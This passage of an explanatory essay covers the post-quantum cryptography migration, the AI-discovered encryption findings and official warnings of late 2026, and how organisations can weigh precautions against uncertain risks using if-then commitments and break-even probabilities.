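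Nobody knows z, but CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption* reports that some experts see a significant chance that code-breaking quantum computers will exist between 2029 and 2031. If one appeared at the end of 2031, an organisation that had switched at the end of 2030 would have exposed anything that needed to stay secret for more than a year. Because z is so uncertain, the useful number is the probability that the encryption fails within x + y years, which an organisation can compare with its break-even probability.

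In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the federal government's most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* notes that this moved the deadline forward by about five years for many organisations, and followed research that had greatly reduced the estimated cost of a code-breaking quantum computer. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, instructed agencies to carry out the order. Agencies have until 2035 to switch their remaining systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

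The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published its own plan that October. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the old methods and their replacements. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, discouraging their use but still allowing it (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

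Progress has been uneven. CNA reports that 73% of human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses post-quantum encryption. But a study mentioned in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* found only 27% of companies on course to take the necessary precautions in time. One reason is that many applications and devices come with their own encryption, so a company has to update each one separately. Gongora, whose colleague is developing such technology, writes that organisations accept the threat, agree that they must act and then ask whether they can wait a few more years.

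### The encryption warnings of late 2026

AI could shorten z by finding a way to break the old encryption on ordinary computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped improve attacks on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Neither result affected systems in use.

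The scare started on 27 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking, but that it wouldn't put systems in use in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous results. Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός από Guardian και Axios* (2026) recounts that by the next day newspapers were reporting that AI companies might have secret discoveries that could expose bank transactions and government secrets. On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and he had to explain that it wasn't an announcement.

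The result Anthropic published on 30 November was much less alarming. Its unreleased models had found a quantum method for attacking lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The method was faster than earlier ones only at sizes far beyond those in use. The review group calculated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's standards with it would have at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Researchers told NPR that a computer capable of the attack would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

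Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the release a "nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi thought the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" beforehand. They were right that this method didn't put anyone's bank account in danger. But Anthropic also said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice, which matters to anyone choosing encryption meant to last for decades.

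Two days later, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a separate joint warning that AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

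In its own advisory, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch immediately. A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, so the advisory is consistent with the joint statement, although some readers thought the two conflicted. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions. Attackers who copy a message they can't read today may be able to read it in ten years.

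On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their switch to those standards, starting with the most critical systems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also plans to retire the old methods sooner, but gave no new dates. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST named no specific algorithm and doesn't seem to have addressed the undisclosed findings.

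The official statements therefore confirm that AI companies found something relevant to the security of current encryption, but not that anyone can read a bank's traffic. The more specific claims are weaker evidence. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the findings, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods that the discovery might be a way to attack a common kind of elliptic curve with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken". He added that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out.

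Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, had taken the opposite view a few days earlier. He said that no mathematical attack run on an ordinary computer would break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography at the key sizes people use, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The official statements make such a categorical denial harder to defend, though they don't show that he was wrong.

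Most of those urging calm still wanted people to upgrade their encryption. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but told businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. A TechCentral.ie columnist who has seen no convincing evidence that AI will wipe out all life on Earth also thought people should take the security warnings seriously. Quantum computers were already a good reason for organisations to switch, so someone who gave the AI reports little weight could still decide to do so.

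Deciding how fast to switch was harder. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the switch a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian feared that hurried changes, made without the years of planning and testing that went into the Y2K repairs, could bring down important systems. The alarm also caused financial losses. CNA reports that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by nearly 14% on 3 December.

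An organisation due to switch encryption in 2030 could finish in 2028 instead, which would protect the messages it sends in those two years and prevent forgeries if somebody breaks the old encryption before 2030. It should compare that benefit with only the extra cost and disruption of hurrying, because it will have to pay most of the cost of switching anyway. Hurrying might be worthwhile for an intelligence agency but not for a shop.

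### Preparing while people still disagree

The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to protect anyone. The worked example above shows the same dilemma with known numbers, which governments rarely have.

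Organisations can start with measures that would help whether or not the forecast is right. In encryption, these include listing where each method is used, making methods easy to replace, and combining an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, recommended easy replacement and combined methods after a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattices and reviewers found a fatal mistake in it. He didn't think anyone should delay the switch. The review group gave much the same advice in 2026 about a result that was correct but impractical. The measures were sensible in both cases, so organisations could start on them before mathematicians had finished checking the results.

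But these measures can't protect messages that attackers have already copied, and listing vulnerable systems doesn't fix them. An organisation may also do the easy work first and then feel that it has prepared. CBS News reports that the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that an organisation can't fix immediately. This reduces the danger but leaves the old encryption in place.

People who disagree about whether a danger is coming can also make an if-then commitment, which is an agreement to take a specific action if a specific test gives a certain result. For example, an AI company might promise to tighten its security before releasing any model that can complete a particular simulated attack. A sceptic can agree to this because it requires little of the company if its models never become able to complete the attack. It is also a good reply to Gongora's organisations, because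 anyone who wants to wait has to specify which result would lead them to act.

But the trigger has to fire early enough to leave time for the repair. Suppose a repair takes 18 months and models' scores on a hacking test double every six months. The scores will double three times during the repair, so the trigger must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If testers check only every six months, the scores could double once more before anybody notices, so the trigger must be set at one-sixteenth. Models at that level will look harmless, and sceptics will be tempted to call the trigger a false alarm. *When should the fire alarm go off* compares the problem to a building's sprinklers, which should come on for a fire but not for dust in the air.

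A trigger can also fail because the evidence is secret. A hospital might have promised to replace its elliptic-curve encryption once someone published a practical attack. It would still have been waiting in early December, although AI companies had already told the government about relevant discoveries. A trigger can also fail because tests miss an ability that a model has, or because a company abandons its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

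Independent measurement can help settle the disagreement. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic privately shared its lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, so the review group could publish an assessment on the same day as the papers. That assessment was more reliable than Anthropic's own reassurance or Mumtaz's ridicule. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A serious attack that fails is some evidence that a method is secure, but outsiders can't tell what it means when a company publishes nothing.

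In the worked example, a perfect test that showed immediately whether the danger was real would let people prepare only when they needed to. At a 24% probability of danger, this would reduce their expected cost from 34 to 26.4, so the test would be worth buying at any price below 7.6. It would be worth nothing if the result came only once the danger was obvious, because people could learn the same thing by waiting.

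Real measurements are slower and less certain. Claude took about a week to develop its attack on the weakened cipher in July, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Reviewers also depend on companies and governments to show them the evidence. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the undisclosed discoveries are sworn to secrecy, so the public can't check the findings. Even the launch of the review group added to the speculation, because people knew about it before they saw anything the group had reviewed.

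### Tiny and invented probabilities

The cost-loss rule can justify almost any precaution if the claimed loss is large enough. Suppose a critic claims that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe a trillion times as bad as cancelling it. According to the rule, the scientists should cancel. If they object that the chance is really one in a trillion trillion, the critic can propose a worse catastrophe. Nobody can check probabilities like these, and cancelling the experiment might have an equally tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a discovery that would have prevented one.

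When the probability is uncertain but not completely made up, it helps to start from the break-even point. In the act-now-or-wait example, the decision depends only on whether the probability is above one in seven, so 24% and 31% lead to the same choice. The starting estimates of AI extinction mentioned earlier ran from one in 10,000 to one in six. Across that whole range, a precaution that breaks even at one in 100,000 would be worthwhile, and one that breaks even at one in two would not. If the break-even point is one in 100, the answer depends on which estimate is used, so better evidence would be most valuable in that case.

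These comparisons assume that the precaution works completely. If it would remove only 1% of the danger, the break-even probability is a hundred times higher. One in 100,000 becomes one in 1,000, which is well inside the disputed range. For an unfamiliar danger, the 1% may be as much of a guess as the probability of the danger. People who argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe often spend much less time on how much a particular rule would reduce the risk.

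The rule also applies to only one danger at a time. A hospital might find that new encryption, better backups, a second generator and a stockpile of masks all satisfy the rule, but be unable to afford all four. It then has to rank them by how much expected loss each prevents per dollar. Even if everyone on the board believes a warning about AI, the hospital may fund the generator first if the generator ranks higher.
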